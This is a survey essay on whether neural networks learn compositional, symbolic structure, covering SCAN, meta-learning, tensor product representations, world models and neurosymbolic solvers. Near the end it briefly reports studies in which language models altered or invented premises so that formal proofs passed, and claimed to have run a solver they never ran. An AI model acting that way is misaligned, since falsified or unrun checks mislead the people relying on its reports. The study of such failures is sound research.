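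*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily measure strong generalisation. The jump test is also unfair in one respect, because a network that starts with no knowledge of English has no evidence that "jump" combines with "twice" in the way "walk" does. A follow-up study therefore tested new arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right". According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), this study found considerably more evidence of systematic generalisation, but the researchers still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally. Convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones, but their errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not fully learned any of the rules.

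### Practice on 100,000 small languages

If a network lacks evidence that new words combine like old ones, practice with new words might provide it. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried this with a standard transformer and 100,000 generated languages, in which made-up words stand for coloured circles or ways of arranging them. In one language, "dax" is a red circle and "lug" is a blue one. "Fep" triples the circle before it, so "dax fep" means red, red, red. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" means blue, red.

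For each language, the network received 14 phrases with their translations and had to translate new ones. Memorising the meaning of "dax" did not help, because the word could mean something else in the next language. The network had to learn to work out meanings and rules from the examples. Lake and Baroni then froze the weights and tested the network on a language it had not practised.

Twenty-five people who studied the same kind of examples translated 80.7% of the new phrases correctly, and the network averaged 82.4%. It also made some of the same mistakes, partly because Lake and Baroni had included typical human mistakes in its training. On SCAN, similar practice, in which words exchanged meanings, cut the error rate on the jump test from 99.27% to 0.22%, but the network still got every answer wrong when the test required longer action sequences.

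The result refutes the claim that an ordinary network cannot learn to use a new word in combinations, since the network had no added symbolic machinery. Lake and Baroni went further, saying they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, though they acknowledged that the method works only when a new language is similar to the ones the network practiced on.

Two studies in 2026 found that it often fails even then. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested Lake and Baroni's most systematic network on 100 randomly generated phrases, each with every assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 of the phrases right under every assignment and 25 under none. For one phrase, accuracy ranged from 16% to 62% depending on which colour the network had previously seen only by itself, which should make no difference to a learner that knows the rules.

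The network also could not learn a word that meant "repeat nine times" or "repeat once", because the rules it had practised always produced between two and eight circles. Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained another network without any rules that produced four circles. It could not reliably learn "repeat four times", although it had practised rules that produced fewer circles and rules that produced more. They strongly suspect that people would not have this trouble, but they did not test anyone.

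### Every part right and the whole wrong

In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) retrained the network, which scored 95.2% on the standard test. They found the test less demanding than it looked. Of its 200 languages, 178 used a set of three rule types that had already occurred together in training. Most questions required only putting new words into familiar patterns.

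One test measured whether the network could combine two rules. One rule, here called "swap", switches the order of what is on either side of it, and the other, "keep", leaves the order unchanged. If "keep" applies first, "red swap blue keep green swap pink" means pink, blue, green, red. The network got every phrase of this form wrong. About 80% of its answers would have been correct if both rules had been "swap", which in this example would give pink, green, blue, red. When the two rules exchanged places, it got 2.6% right.

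The network could do each part separately. When Willkomm and colleagues asked it for only the inner part of each phrase, or gave it the correct inner result and asked it to finish, it was right in at least 98.8% of cases. Both rules, the length of the phrases and the type of language were all within the range of its training. Size does not seem to be the main problem either, since doubling the network's width raised its score on the standard test by only about two percentage points.

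But the network had to give its final answer without writing any intermediate steps. These figures suggest that it would have solved nearly all the phrases if it could have written down the inner result and read it back. Language models can do this, so the experiment may be a poor guide to how they behave. Willkomm and colleagues suspect that large models have a similar weakness, hidden by the volume and variety of their training data. Results from a network with 1.4 million parameters that has seen only coloured circles are weak evidence for that, and tests on language models themselves are more informative.

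### Oliver's kiwis and the Tower of Hanoi

In 2024, researchers at Apple released GSM-Symbolic, which turns school maths problems from a well-known test into templates and fills them with new names and numbers. A model that has learned the method should do equally well on every version, but the tested models' accuracy varied between versions and generally fell when the numbers changed. The strongest models lost little accuracy.

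Irrelevant remarks lowered accuracy more, by as much as 65% for some models. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Critics replied that chance could explain some of the variation between versions, and that larger numbers make the arithmetic harder. A pupil might also assume that every detail in an exam question matters.

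A second Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), tested models that reason in writing before they answer. One of its puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, so ten discs need 1,023 moves and fifteen need 32,767. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size, even when the prompt included a correct method.

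Critics pointed out that the models had to list every move, and that the longest lists would not fit within their output limits. Some of the study's river-crossing puzzles were also impossible, because a boat that holds three cannot take six or more pairs across under the rules, but the study counted them as failures. Models could write a short program to print the Hanoi moves when a critic asked for that instead of the full list.

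These objections explain only part of the result. One model solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves but failed a solvable river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. This may be because the Tower of Hanoi is more familiar, as a standard exercise in programming textbooks.

A collapse on long puzzles also doesn't show that a model lacks the rule. If it makes each move correctly with probability 0.999 and never corrects its mistakes, it will complete all 1,023 moves of a ten-disc puzzle only about 36% of the time. With fifteen discs, which take 32,767 moves, it would almost never finish. A person writing out that many moves by hand would probably make a mistake too, but an ordinary program would not.

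### Olympiad medals and FrontierMath

Both Apple studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are several generations old. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point out that neither the design nor the training of language models explicitly encourages them to represent or manipulate symbols. Yet such models reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems each year.

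FrontierMath, a test run by the research group Epoch AI, has much harder problems. When its top tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning it was so easy that it could not distinguish the best models.

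To do this, a model has to combine known methods in new ways, sometimes over a long chain of reasoning, because matching each problem to one it has already seen would not work. This settles the engineer's first question, at least in mathematics, by showing that networks without built-in symbols can learn to combine known parts in new ways at a level few people reach.

FrontierMath is less informative about how models combine known parts. Unlike SCAN, it does not control which combinations occurred in training. The models also write out their reasoning, so they work partly with written symbols, even though nobody built symbols into the network. A high score on a few dozen problems doesn't show how often a model will fail on routine work.

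### Lappin's comparison with people

In the June 2026 review *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin argues that language models match or beat people at many language tasks but process language differently. Lappin rejects both the view that the models merely repeat their training data and the view that they have general intelligence.

One of Lappin's examples shows how easily a test can mislead. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", the verb "holds" has to agree with "man", and "are" with "keys". In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues reported that early transformers did worse than chance on such sentences, although they were nearly perfect when "near the cabinet" was left out. Lampinen later noticed that people in these experiments had received instructions that the models had not. With two example sentences in the prompt, a model with 7 billion parameters did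 at least as well as people, and a model ten times larger beat them on almost every type of sentence.

Other differences between people and models remained. Jang and colleagues had both rate how natural a sentence sounded, either by itself or after seeing a picture. The picture made little difference to people's ratings, but it pulled the models' ratings towards the middle of the scale. The researchers suggest that people filter the picture out, while a model keeps everything in its context. This is good evidence that models process information differently, but not that they are worse at combining information.

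Lappin's conclusion about reasoning is more critical. Models that do well on material like their training data often do worse on other material. Duchnowski and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 problems such as choosing what to pack in a bag with a weight limit, reworded so they no longer resembled the textbook versions. Accuracy fell quickly as the number of items grew. A simple procedure that always takes the best-looking next step matched or beat most of the models.

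Those problems are hard for any method, the researchers did not test people on them, and both models date from 2024. Lappin's other evidence on reasoning also comes from models released in 2025 or earlier, some much earlier, so it cannot show that the best models of late 2026 have the same weakness. Lappin also concludes that models are mostly less efficient than people at learning to reason, but the studies in the review compare scores on familiar and unfamiliar material, not how much training people and models need.

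### How much practice does it take?

Lake and Baroni's 2023 experiment allows a more direct comparison. People learned the small language from 14 examples in a session averaging 23 minutes. The network also saw 14 examples when tested, but only after practising on 100,000 other languages. Those languages had up to 24 phrases each, or up to 2.4 million in total, and training went through them 50 times.

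The comparison is somewhat unfair to the network, because the adults had used language every day for decades. Lake and Baroni suggest that children may also become systematic through practice, although they accept that no child practises on thousands of artificial grammars. Even so, people could transfer a skill from English to coloured circles, while the network had practised almost exactly the task it was tested on.

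The type of training examples can matter more than the number. Willkomm and colleagues cite a study of visual puzzles in which a network solved 87% of problems that combined three steps. When the researchers removed examples of two-step combinations from its training, the network solved 21%. Someone could add the missing examples, but they would have to know which ones to add. In a symbolic program, the rule for combining two steps also works for three.

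Language models get much of this practice from ordinary text and computer code, which contain an enormous variety of combinations. Developers can also generate more problems in mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the answers. Needing a lot of data is therefore less of an obstacle in those fields than in one where each example comes from an expensive experiment.

### How often does it still fail?

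An average score can hide unreliable behaviour. In Willkomm and colleagues' standard test, the network averaged 95.2%. It got more than 99% of the phrases without rule words right, but only 74% of those in which the main rule joined two phrases of any length. The average was high because the easier types made up most of the test.

In the swap-and-keep experiment, the network passed separate tests of both parts but failed when they were combined, which is a more awkward problem for anyone who has to approve a system for use. A system with 100 operations has a million possible sequences of three, and testers can try only a small share of them. Success on that share is reassuring only if the remaining sequences are similar in ways that affect the network's accuracy. This is hard to judge, as the effect of a single colour on accuracy shows.

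When an interpreter applies written rules, testers can check each rule and the procedure for combining them, because "swap" works the same way wherever it appears. But a false rule will still give false answers, as the firm's outdated record did.

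## Do trained networks form symbolic structure on their own?

A trained network may contain something like the single rule an interpreter uses for "swap", or it may handle each situation separately and still get most answers right. Its answers alone rarely show which, so some researchers study the intermediate vectors it computes.

### Who chases whom?

The simplest way to combine words in a network would be to add their vectors. Suppose the vector for "cats" is (1, 2) and the vector for "dogs" is (3, 1). Their sum is (4, 3) in either order. Adding a vector for "chase" doesn't restore the order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" end up with the same vector. This is an example of the binding problem, the question of how a network can record which pieces of information belong together, such as a word and its place in a sentence. Cognitive scientists have long asked the same question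 about the brain.

A network could avoid the problem by using unrelated vectors for "cats as subject" and "cats as object". But with 50,000 words and 20 positions, it would need a million vectors, and learning one would not help it learn the others.

Smolensky's tensor product representation, which he set out in full in 1990, needs only 50,020. It has one vector for each word and one for each role, such as subject or object. Let the role vectors be (1, 1) for the subject and (1, −1) for the object. To bind a word to a role, we multiply each number in the word's vector by each number in the role's vector and write the results in a grid, or matrix. The code for the sentence is the sum of these matrices:

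```
                  cats as subject    dogs as object     sum

cats chase dogs       1   1              3  −3          4  −2
                      2   2       +      1  −1     =    3   1

                  dogs as subject    cats as object     sum

dogs chase cats       3   3              1  −1          4   2
                      1   1       +      2  −2     =    3  −1
```

The two sentences now have different codes. In both, the left-hand column is still the plain sum (4, 3), but the right-hand column shows who chases whom.

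We can also recover each word from the total, a step called unbinding. The average of each row gives the subject, because the two numbers in each row of an object's matrix cancel out. For "cats chase dogs", the averages are 1 and 2, which is the vector for "cats". For "dogs chase cats", they are 3 and 1, which is the vector for "dogs". Half the difference between the two numbers in each row gives the object.

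The example leaves out the verb because the verb would need a third role. Unbinding is exact only if no role vector is a combination of the others, and vectors of two numbers allow only two such roles. Real networks use vectors of thousands of numbers, which have room for many more roles.

### Fitting a formula to a network

Smolensky proposed this code as a way to design networks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, asked whether ordinary networks develop it through training alone. Smolensky is one of the paper's four authors. Their method, DISCOVER, has four steps:

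1. Take a trained network and collect the vectors it computes for many inputs.
2. Guess which items and roles those vectors encode, for example the letters of a list and their positions.
3. Fit a tensor product formula to the vectors. A computer adjusts the formula's item and role vectors, along with a final transformation that stretches and rotates the matrix into a list of numbers, until the results are as close as possible to the network's own vectors.
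4. Put the formula's vectors into the network in place of its own, and see whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

The first test used ten recurrent networks that had learned to reverse lists of letters. When the formula's roles counted each letter's position from both ends of the list, the networks given its vectors still reversed at least 99.98% of the test lists correctly. When the formula gave every letter the same role, which is plain addition, they did very badly. But plain addition was a good approximation for networks trained to sort letters into alphabetical order, a task in which the original order doesn't matter.

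The method can fail, which makes its successes more informative. One scheme, which defined a letter's role by the letters on either side of it, gave a worse approximation than a scheme based on positions, even though it had 729 roles instead of 21 and therefore many more parameters to adjust. Across three list tasks and four network designs, including two kinds of transformer, the position scheme always averaged at least 97%.

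### The full stop in seven language models

A language model computes a separate vector for each word and punctuation mark at each layer. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the vector for a full stop summarises the sentence before it. They tested seven open models, from GPT-2 to the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. For each model, they trained a small extra network to reconstruct a sentence from its full stop's vector alone.

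The reader was always right on sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", even when the vectors it received came from a formula with roles for subject, verb and object.

On more complicated sentences, such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer," the reader did better with the formula's vectors than with the model's own. It reconstructed 71% of the sentences exactly from the middle-layer vectors of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 96% from the formula's vectors. This is surprising because the reader had trained only on the model's vectors, and the formula's were approximations of them.

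McCoy and colleagues think the model's vectors roughly follow the tensor product pattern, with other variation on top. The reader learned to use that pattern, and the formula gave it a cleaner copy. Someone who learned to read from untidy handwriting might likewise make fewer mistakes with print.

This seems the most likely explanation, but it doesn't mean that the language model would work better with the cleaner vectors. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted similar formulas to simple sentences. The formulas accounted for over 90% of the variation in models built to summarise text as vectors, but only a little over 60% in ordinary language models. Some of the remaining variation may look like noise to a reader but help the language model predict what comes next.

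For the complicated sentences, roles based on a word's position from each end gave a much better approximation than roles based on grammar, so the full stop seems to hold mainly an ordered list of words.

### Editing a sentence inside GPT-OSS

The reader was an added component, so its success does not show that a language model uses this structure itself. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested GPT-OSS on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. They replaced the model's vectors for each entire question at all 25 layers, then let the model answer.

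The best formulas used roles suited to the task, such as "second letter in list x" or "adjective describing the object". They also represented each word's vector as containing information about the earlier words. With these formulas, average accuracy on every task stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's normal accuracy.

If the vectors really are sums of bound pairs, we should be able to change one pair without affecting the rest. For the problem −2 + 3 × −4, the researchers subtracted the formula's code for 3 in its position and added the code for 8 there. The model should then answer −34 instead of −14, and edits of this kind worked about 98% of the time. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they changed the role of "polite" so that the model behaved as if the economists were polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 0.903.

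An edit like this might only move a word along a line, without affecting anything grammatical. To check, McCoy and colleagues compared two sentences:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian."
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian."

In both sentences, moving "popular" to the librarian takes it from fifth place to eighth. But the librarian is the object of the verb in one sentence and part of the phrase "behind the librarian" in the other. If the model stored only word order, the edit for either sentence would work on both. In the present-tense task, each edit worked every time on its own sentence and never on the other. But in some sentences with clauses such as "who the professor stops", the wrong edit worked up to 61% of the time. So the model's code for these sentences seems to mix grammar with word order.

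### Pairings the formula had not met

These results could also arise if the model had a separate, unrelated vector for every pair and the formula had memorised them. McCoy and colleagues tested this by leaving some pairs out when they fitted the formula. For example, the fitting data might include "doctor" as an object and "chef" as a subject, but never "doctor" as a subject. The formula can then predict the vector for the missing pair only if the model combines words and roles consistently.

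Without such consistency, a formula could at best guess which of two words in a question has which unfamiliar role, and would be right half the time. On the examples the researchers used for tuning, the formula scored 94% for syllogisms and about 100% for the Python and grammar tasks. It scored only 43% in arithmetic, so there is no good evidence of a consistent code for numbers and their positions. In the final tests, the formula clearly beat guessing on all six tasks except arithmetic.

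The researchers left these pairs out of the formula's training data, but GPT-OSS had presumably been trained on many sentences in which a doctor was the subject. The test therefore shows that the model encodes familiar combinations consistently, but not that it can handle new ones. Networks often fail on new combinations, as the "jump" test showed.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may form consistent codes only for combinations that appear in training. If so, this might help explain why the network in Willkomm and colleagues' experiment could apply "swap" and "keep" separately but not together.

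### Three readings of the result

Researchers have drawn three conclusions about symbols from the success of neural networks:

- Symbols can be dropped. Networks do well without them, so symbolic theories are at best rough descriptions of what intelligent systems do. This is eliminativism.
- Networks implement symbols. A network can behave like a symbol system only by containing one, as Fodor and Pylyshyn argued. This is implementationalism.
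- Networks approach symbols without reaching them. The symbolic structure is real and affects behaviour, but it is never exact. Smolensky proposed this view in 1988 and called it limitivism.

McCoy and colleagues choose limitivism. They argue that symbols cannot be dropped, because editing them changes the model's answers in predictable ways. But the edits fail about one time in ten, which they would not expect of an exact symbol system. The reader also scores better with the formula's vectors, which fits a structure that the model only approximates. They add that the deviations may help a network combine strict rules with the looser statistical patterns of ordinary language.

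The argument against dropping symbols is strong for these tasks. The evidence for choosing limitivism over implementationalism is weaker, because an edit can also fail if the researchers have guessed the roles slightly wrong, and then even a network with exact symbols would score below 1. The study also describes how the model stores information but not how it computes with it, and a symbol system needs both symbols and rules that act on them. A short program could solve all six tasks perfectly, so the results may not apply to less orderly uses of language.

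Other researchers describe the same kind of vectors without roles. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) treats a vector as a sum of basic features and proves that, under certain assumptions, only one set of features fits. The two descriptions may be compatible. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) studied a network trained on the board game Othello, in which earlier work had found a separate direction for the state of each square. They showed that all these directions could be calculated from a smaller set of vectors for squares and colours, plus a rule for binding them. A list of features may therefore be correct but omit the relations between them.

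### Directions without a map

Good performance can also hide a lack of structure. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions between points in Manhattan, based on taxi records. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns. A model trained on shortest routes nearly always chose a legal next turn, and 97% of its routes for journeys it had not seen were the shortest possible.

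Choosing legal turns is a weak test, though. In a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random will nearly always make a legal move without keeping any record of the board.

Vafa and colleagues therefore tested whether the model gave the same possible continuations for any two routes that had reached the same intersection and had the same destination, as a true map would. A true map scores 1 on this test, and the model scored 0.10. When they drew the streets implied by the model's routes, some ran in impossible directions or needed flyovers to cross others. Adding random errors at the same rate to routes from the true map distorted the drawing much less.

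The faulty map mattered when the model was forced off its route. Vafa and colleagues randomly replaced some of the model's turns with the legal turn it rated lowest. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%, and at 10% it fell to 6%. A program with a street map would have found a new route after each forced turn.

But the training data was partly at fault. A model trained on random walks through the city scored 0.50 on the map test and still produced valid routes 93% of the time when half its turns were replaced. An Othello model trained on artificially generated games represented the board much more coherently than one trained on championship games. Examples of expert behaviour cover few of the situations that follow a mistake, so a network can learn to copy them without learning much about the rest of the map or board.

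*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a similar problem in a model that predicted the paths of planets accurately. When researchers used it to predict the forces on the planets, the results fitted a nonsensical law instead of Newton's law of gravitation.

It is hard to say how far this applies to current language models. In Vafa and colleagues' study, GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle with three people but scored only 0.21 on the test of consistency. GPT-4 is now several generations old. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reported that even small models can track the people and things in a realistic story better than human readers can.

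### Two identical skulls

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose their favourites from 15 images and the software bred new images from them. The researchers made the other by taking a network with the same layout but random weights and training it in the usual way until it reproduced the skull.

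The networks are so simple that the output of every internal unit can be drawn as an image. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and the two halves of the skull largely share the same weights. Changing one weight might widen the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the two halves don't become symmetrical until the final layer, and changing any weight distorts the picture in meaningless ways.

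Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it splits one idea into several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because those pieces interfere with things they should not affect. They compare it to a badly written program that repeats the same code in many places. Such a program may run perfectly, but improving one copy doesn't improve the others. The researchers suspect that large models have the same fault, and that it makes them worse at learning new things and at handling subjects with little training data.

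The skulls show that two networks can produce identical outputs and still have very different internal structure, but they are weak evidence about language models. The trained network saw every pixel of the one picture it had to draw, so nothing in its training rewarded a more general solution. A language model is trained on far more text than it can memorise, which should favour reusing the same parts.

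The evidence from an actual language model is thin. GPT-3 correctly answered 9 in all three attempts when asked to add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but answered 10 each time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that it counted different objects in different ways, but it may have used a single method that the animal words disrupted. They accept that such errors are harder to find in newer models, but argue that the fractures could remain even when the answers are right.

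Some evidence from other networks is more encouraging. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that when data come from several independent sources, transformers tend to represent each source separately. For five sources with three possible states each, this takes 10 dimensions in total, while a separate code for each combination of states would take 242. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay published by the AI company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative responses separately.

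A network could still be fractured even if its neurons have clear roles. For example, it could have one neuron for counting bricks and another for counting apples. McCoy and colleagues' results do not rule out fracture either, because they fitted a new formula for each task. GPT-OSS could have one consistent code for the subject of a sentence when it forms the passive and a different one when it changes the tense. Fitting one formula to several tasks at once would test this directly.

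### Which role do symbols keep?

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, suggest a division of labour between symbols and networks. They distinguish the problem a system solves from the steps it takes to solve it. The rules of arithmetic, for example, define the right answer to a sum, whether someone works it out on paper, with an abacus or in their head.

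Some researchers argue that symbols still best describe many of the problems that minds and machines solve. But neural networks can now combine ideas, produce new sentences and learn from a few examples, so these abilities are no longer good evidence that a mind works in symbolic steps. In one study, for instance, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 wrote had a grammatical structure found in no sentence of its training text.

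Griffiths and colleagues also point out that these networks learned from data that symbolic systems had produced, such as language, mathematics and computer code. People therefore supplied a great deal of symbolic structure without building it into the network. McCoy, who worked on both papers, argues in the later one that symbols are part of the network's internal processing as well as its training.

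Learning the structure this way takes a lot of data. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that people learn language from about 10 million to 100 million words, whereas large language models train on trillions. Models trained on only as many words as a person learns from are much less capable.

### Does emergent structure make built-in structure unnecessary?

McCoy and colleagues' results count against Hinton's comparison of symbols to the aether. Networks of several designs developed codes that closely resemble words bound to roles, even though none of them had to use roles. This suggests that such structure is useful for tasks like grammar and logic, whatever the system is made of.

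The same results weaken the case for building symbolic structure into networks. If training on enough text produces that structure anyway, engineers gain less from designing special parts for symbols. They may still gain something where data are scarce, or where the examples cover too few of the possible cases, as the shortest taxi routes did. Sutton could fairly count these results as support for the bitter lesson.

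But emergent structure does not replace explicit knowledge. It exists in vectors that the network computes for one input and then discards. To read it, McCoy and colleagues had to guess the roles in advance, and analysing one model on six narrow tasks took more than 3,000 hours on graphics processors. Nobody could use this method to look up the address of Ana's firm or check the source of that address.

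Models also still benefit from structure prepared by others. In *World Agent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to keep a simulated world running by turning story events into correct changes to an explicit record of it. The models' scores fell steadily as the researchers removed ready-made structure from the world, and all eight were weakest at checking causes and effects. This is a reason to give models a well-organised record to work with, which engineers can do without changing the network's design.

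## How are symbolic structure and learned models combined, and does it help?

Engineers can store rules, facts or programs in ordinary software that exchanges information with a neural network, rather than relying on the network to form symbolic structure during training. Researchers call these combinations hybrid or neurosymbolic systems. In a 2020 lecture, the computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted them into networks with symbols as inputs and outputs, symbolic programs that call a network, networks that absorb rules during training, networks that pass their output to a symbolic reasoner, and networks with a symbolic reasoner inside. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Sarker, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) found 43 papers on hybrids at five leading AI conferences from 2011 to 2020. None belonged to the last category, which Kautz had meant as a future goal.

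Another way to sort hybrids is by what passes between the two parts:

| What the learned model does | What it sends | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Translates a problem for a solver | Statements in logic | An answer |
| Looks things up in a knowledge graph | A query | Facts |
| Learns with the help of rules | Probabilities | Corrections to its weights |
| Guides a symbolic search | Suggestions | The results of trying them |
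| Writes a program that models the world | The program | Predictions |

Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call neuro-symbolic AI a "broad church" but consider it the most promising route to systems that combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning. They reject the view that larger models will be enough. To test their position, we need to compare the same model with and without the added symbolic structure, and see whether the difference remains when the model improves. Even when the symbolic part is exact, it can give a wrong answer if the learned model gives it the wrong input.

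### Translating a problem for a solver

Suppose a language model reads: "Nobody who works in Lisbon has 24 June off. Carla has 24 June off. Does Carla work in Lisbon?" It can translate this into logic and pass the result to a solver, a program that works out answers from formal statements by fixed rules:

```
For all x: if WorksIn(x, Lisbon), then not DayOff(x, 24 June)
DayOff(Carla, 24 June)
Question: WorksIn(Carla, Lisbon)?
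```

The solver assumes that Carla works in Lisbon. The rule then implies that she does not have 24 June off, which contradicts the second line, so the answer is no.

Having a solver apply the rules step by step is attractive because models often understand rules that they cannot follow reliably, as Thimmaiah and colleagues found with swapped operators. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) reports the same pattern in problems about formal languages. When a language model graded the wrong answers, it gave notably lower marks for applying the rules step by step than for understanding the terms.

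In an early test, *Logic-LM* (Pan et al., 2023) compared GPT-4 reasoning step by step in English with GPT-4 translating problems into symbolic form for a solver. Using the solver raised accuracy from 68% to 80% on ProofWriter, but lowered it from 99% to 83% on ProntoQA, which has simpler problems. GPT-4 already made almost no reasoning mistakes on ProntoQA, so translation mainly added new errors.

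A mistranslation can be hard to notice. If the model writes the Lisbon rule as "if someone does not have 24 June off, they work in Lisbon", the solver can no longer answer the question about Carla, and it will conclude that any colleague without the holiday works in Lisbon.

Small models make many such errors, as well as simpler formatting errors. In *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning*, Thatikonda, Han and colleagues (2026) reduced these errors by training small models on examples that larger models had written. They also split the task into two steps, in which the model listed the relations it would need, such as WorksIn and DayOff, and then wrote the statements.

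The model may also have to choose a solver. In *SymbolLKG* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B chose the intended one of three solvers for 86% of 500 problems. It always chose correctly on two of the five problem sets but did so only 53% of the time on ProntoQA, where it tended to pick a prover that can answer "unknown" over one that works forward from the given facts. The difference matters because ProntoQA makes the closed-world assumption, so a fact that does not follow counts as false, not unknown.

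Stronger models write better logic, but their remaining errors are harder for software to catch. For example, a compiler rejects code with a missing bracket but accepts a well-formed rule that is backwards. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that the first error in a stronger model's formal proof is more likely to be a mistake in logic than in grammar, although these models failed too rarely for detailed statistics. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) tested models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on translating a textbook into formal language. A few of the strongest wrote almost no code that failed to compile, but every model scored well below full marks.

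*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) looked for a more worrying error, in which a model changes the premises to make a proof succeed. The models translated English premises into Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs. Deliberate cheating was rare. But when translation and proof were separate steps, GPT-5 invented assumptions while writing the proof, and DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated premises. Comparing the two steps exposed GPT-5's additions, but a second language model acting as judge did not detect DeepSeek-R1's mistranslations.

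A model may even skip the solver and claim to have used it. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that models doing legal reasoning wrote code for a solver, did not run it, and reported that one statement followed from another or contradicted it. When the researchers ran the code, the solver found neither. Ordinary software can prevent this by running the solver itself and passing on the result. The study also found cases in which the solver was right because it applied an unstated constraint that the models had overlooked, so using a solver was sometimes worth the risks.

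### A router on a Raspberry Pi

*Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen, 2026) describes a system that avoids the translation problem by answering most questions without a language model. The system runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and uses Phi-4-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. A router sends arithmetic, algebra and logic questions to exact solvers, and only word problems to the model.

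To sort a question, the router replaces each word or sign with one of 12 types, so "Calculate 4 + 3" becomes command, number, operator, number. Four small automata, machines that accept or reject sequences, then each check whether the sequence fits a particular category. A learning algorithm built the automata from yes-or-no judgements by the model and a simpler classifier, and checked them against 40 labelled questions.

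The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 100 new questions, 25 of each kind. In Program-of-Thought, the model writes a Python program for each question. The tool-calling agent could use the same solvers as the router, but the model had to decide when and how to use them.

| System | Arithmetic | Algebra | Logic | Word problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router, up to 512 tokens | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 98.3 |
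| Router, up to 30 tokens | 100 | 100 | 100 | 12 | 78.0 |
| Program-of-Thought | 96 | 88 | 16 | 88 | 72.0 |
| Tool-calling agent | 95 | 76 | 59 | 5 | 58.7 |

The overall scores exaggerate what routing achieved. About half of the router's lead over the tool-calling agent came from letting the model write longer answers to word problems. Of its 26-point lead over Program-of-Thought, 21 points came from the logic questions, where Program-of-Thought required the model to turn English rules into Python.

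The tool-calling agent often did not call the logic engine, and it wrote malformed requests to the algebra solver. A larger model would probably make far fewer of these mistakes, so the router would help less, but Sadhu and colleagues did not test one. The questions were also easy to sort and translate. Hand-written sorting rules scored 99.0%, slightly more than the learned router, and the logic questions used sentences so regular that a simple program could parse them, such as "All cats are animals".

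The hand-written version got only one question wrong, and that question contained an ambiguous phrase. Allan has 40 cannolis and twice as much corn. He buys 60 more cannolis and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". The expected total is 200, which is correct if "the number of cannolis" means the 60 he has just bought. The model used the 100 he now has and answered 240.

This design is sensible for a device without an internet connection, and the solvers take about a hundredth of a second or less. But with the longer answers, the router used more energy than Program-of-Thought, about 141 milliwatt-hours per question compared with 95.

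### Looking facts up in a graph

A language model can turn a question such as "Which colleagues have 24 June off?" into a query, which a database then answers. In 2023, Juan Sequeda, Dean Allemang and Bryon Jacob tested GPT-4 on questions of this kind about an insurance company's data. GPT-4 got 16% of the answers right when it wrote queries for the database tables, and 54% when it wrote them for a knowledge graph built over the same data. On questions that involved many tables, accuracy rose from zero to more than a third with the knowledge graph.

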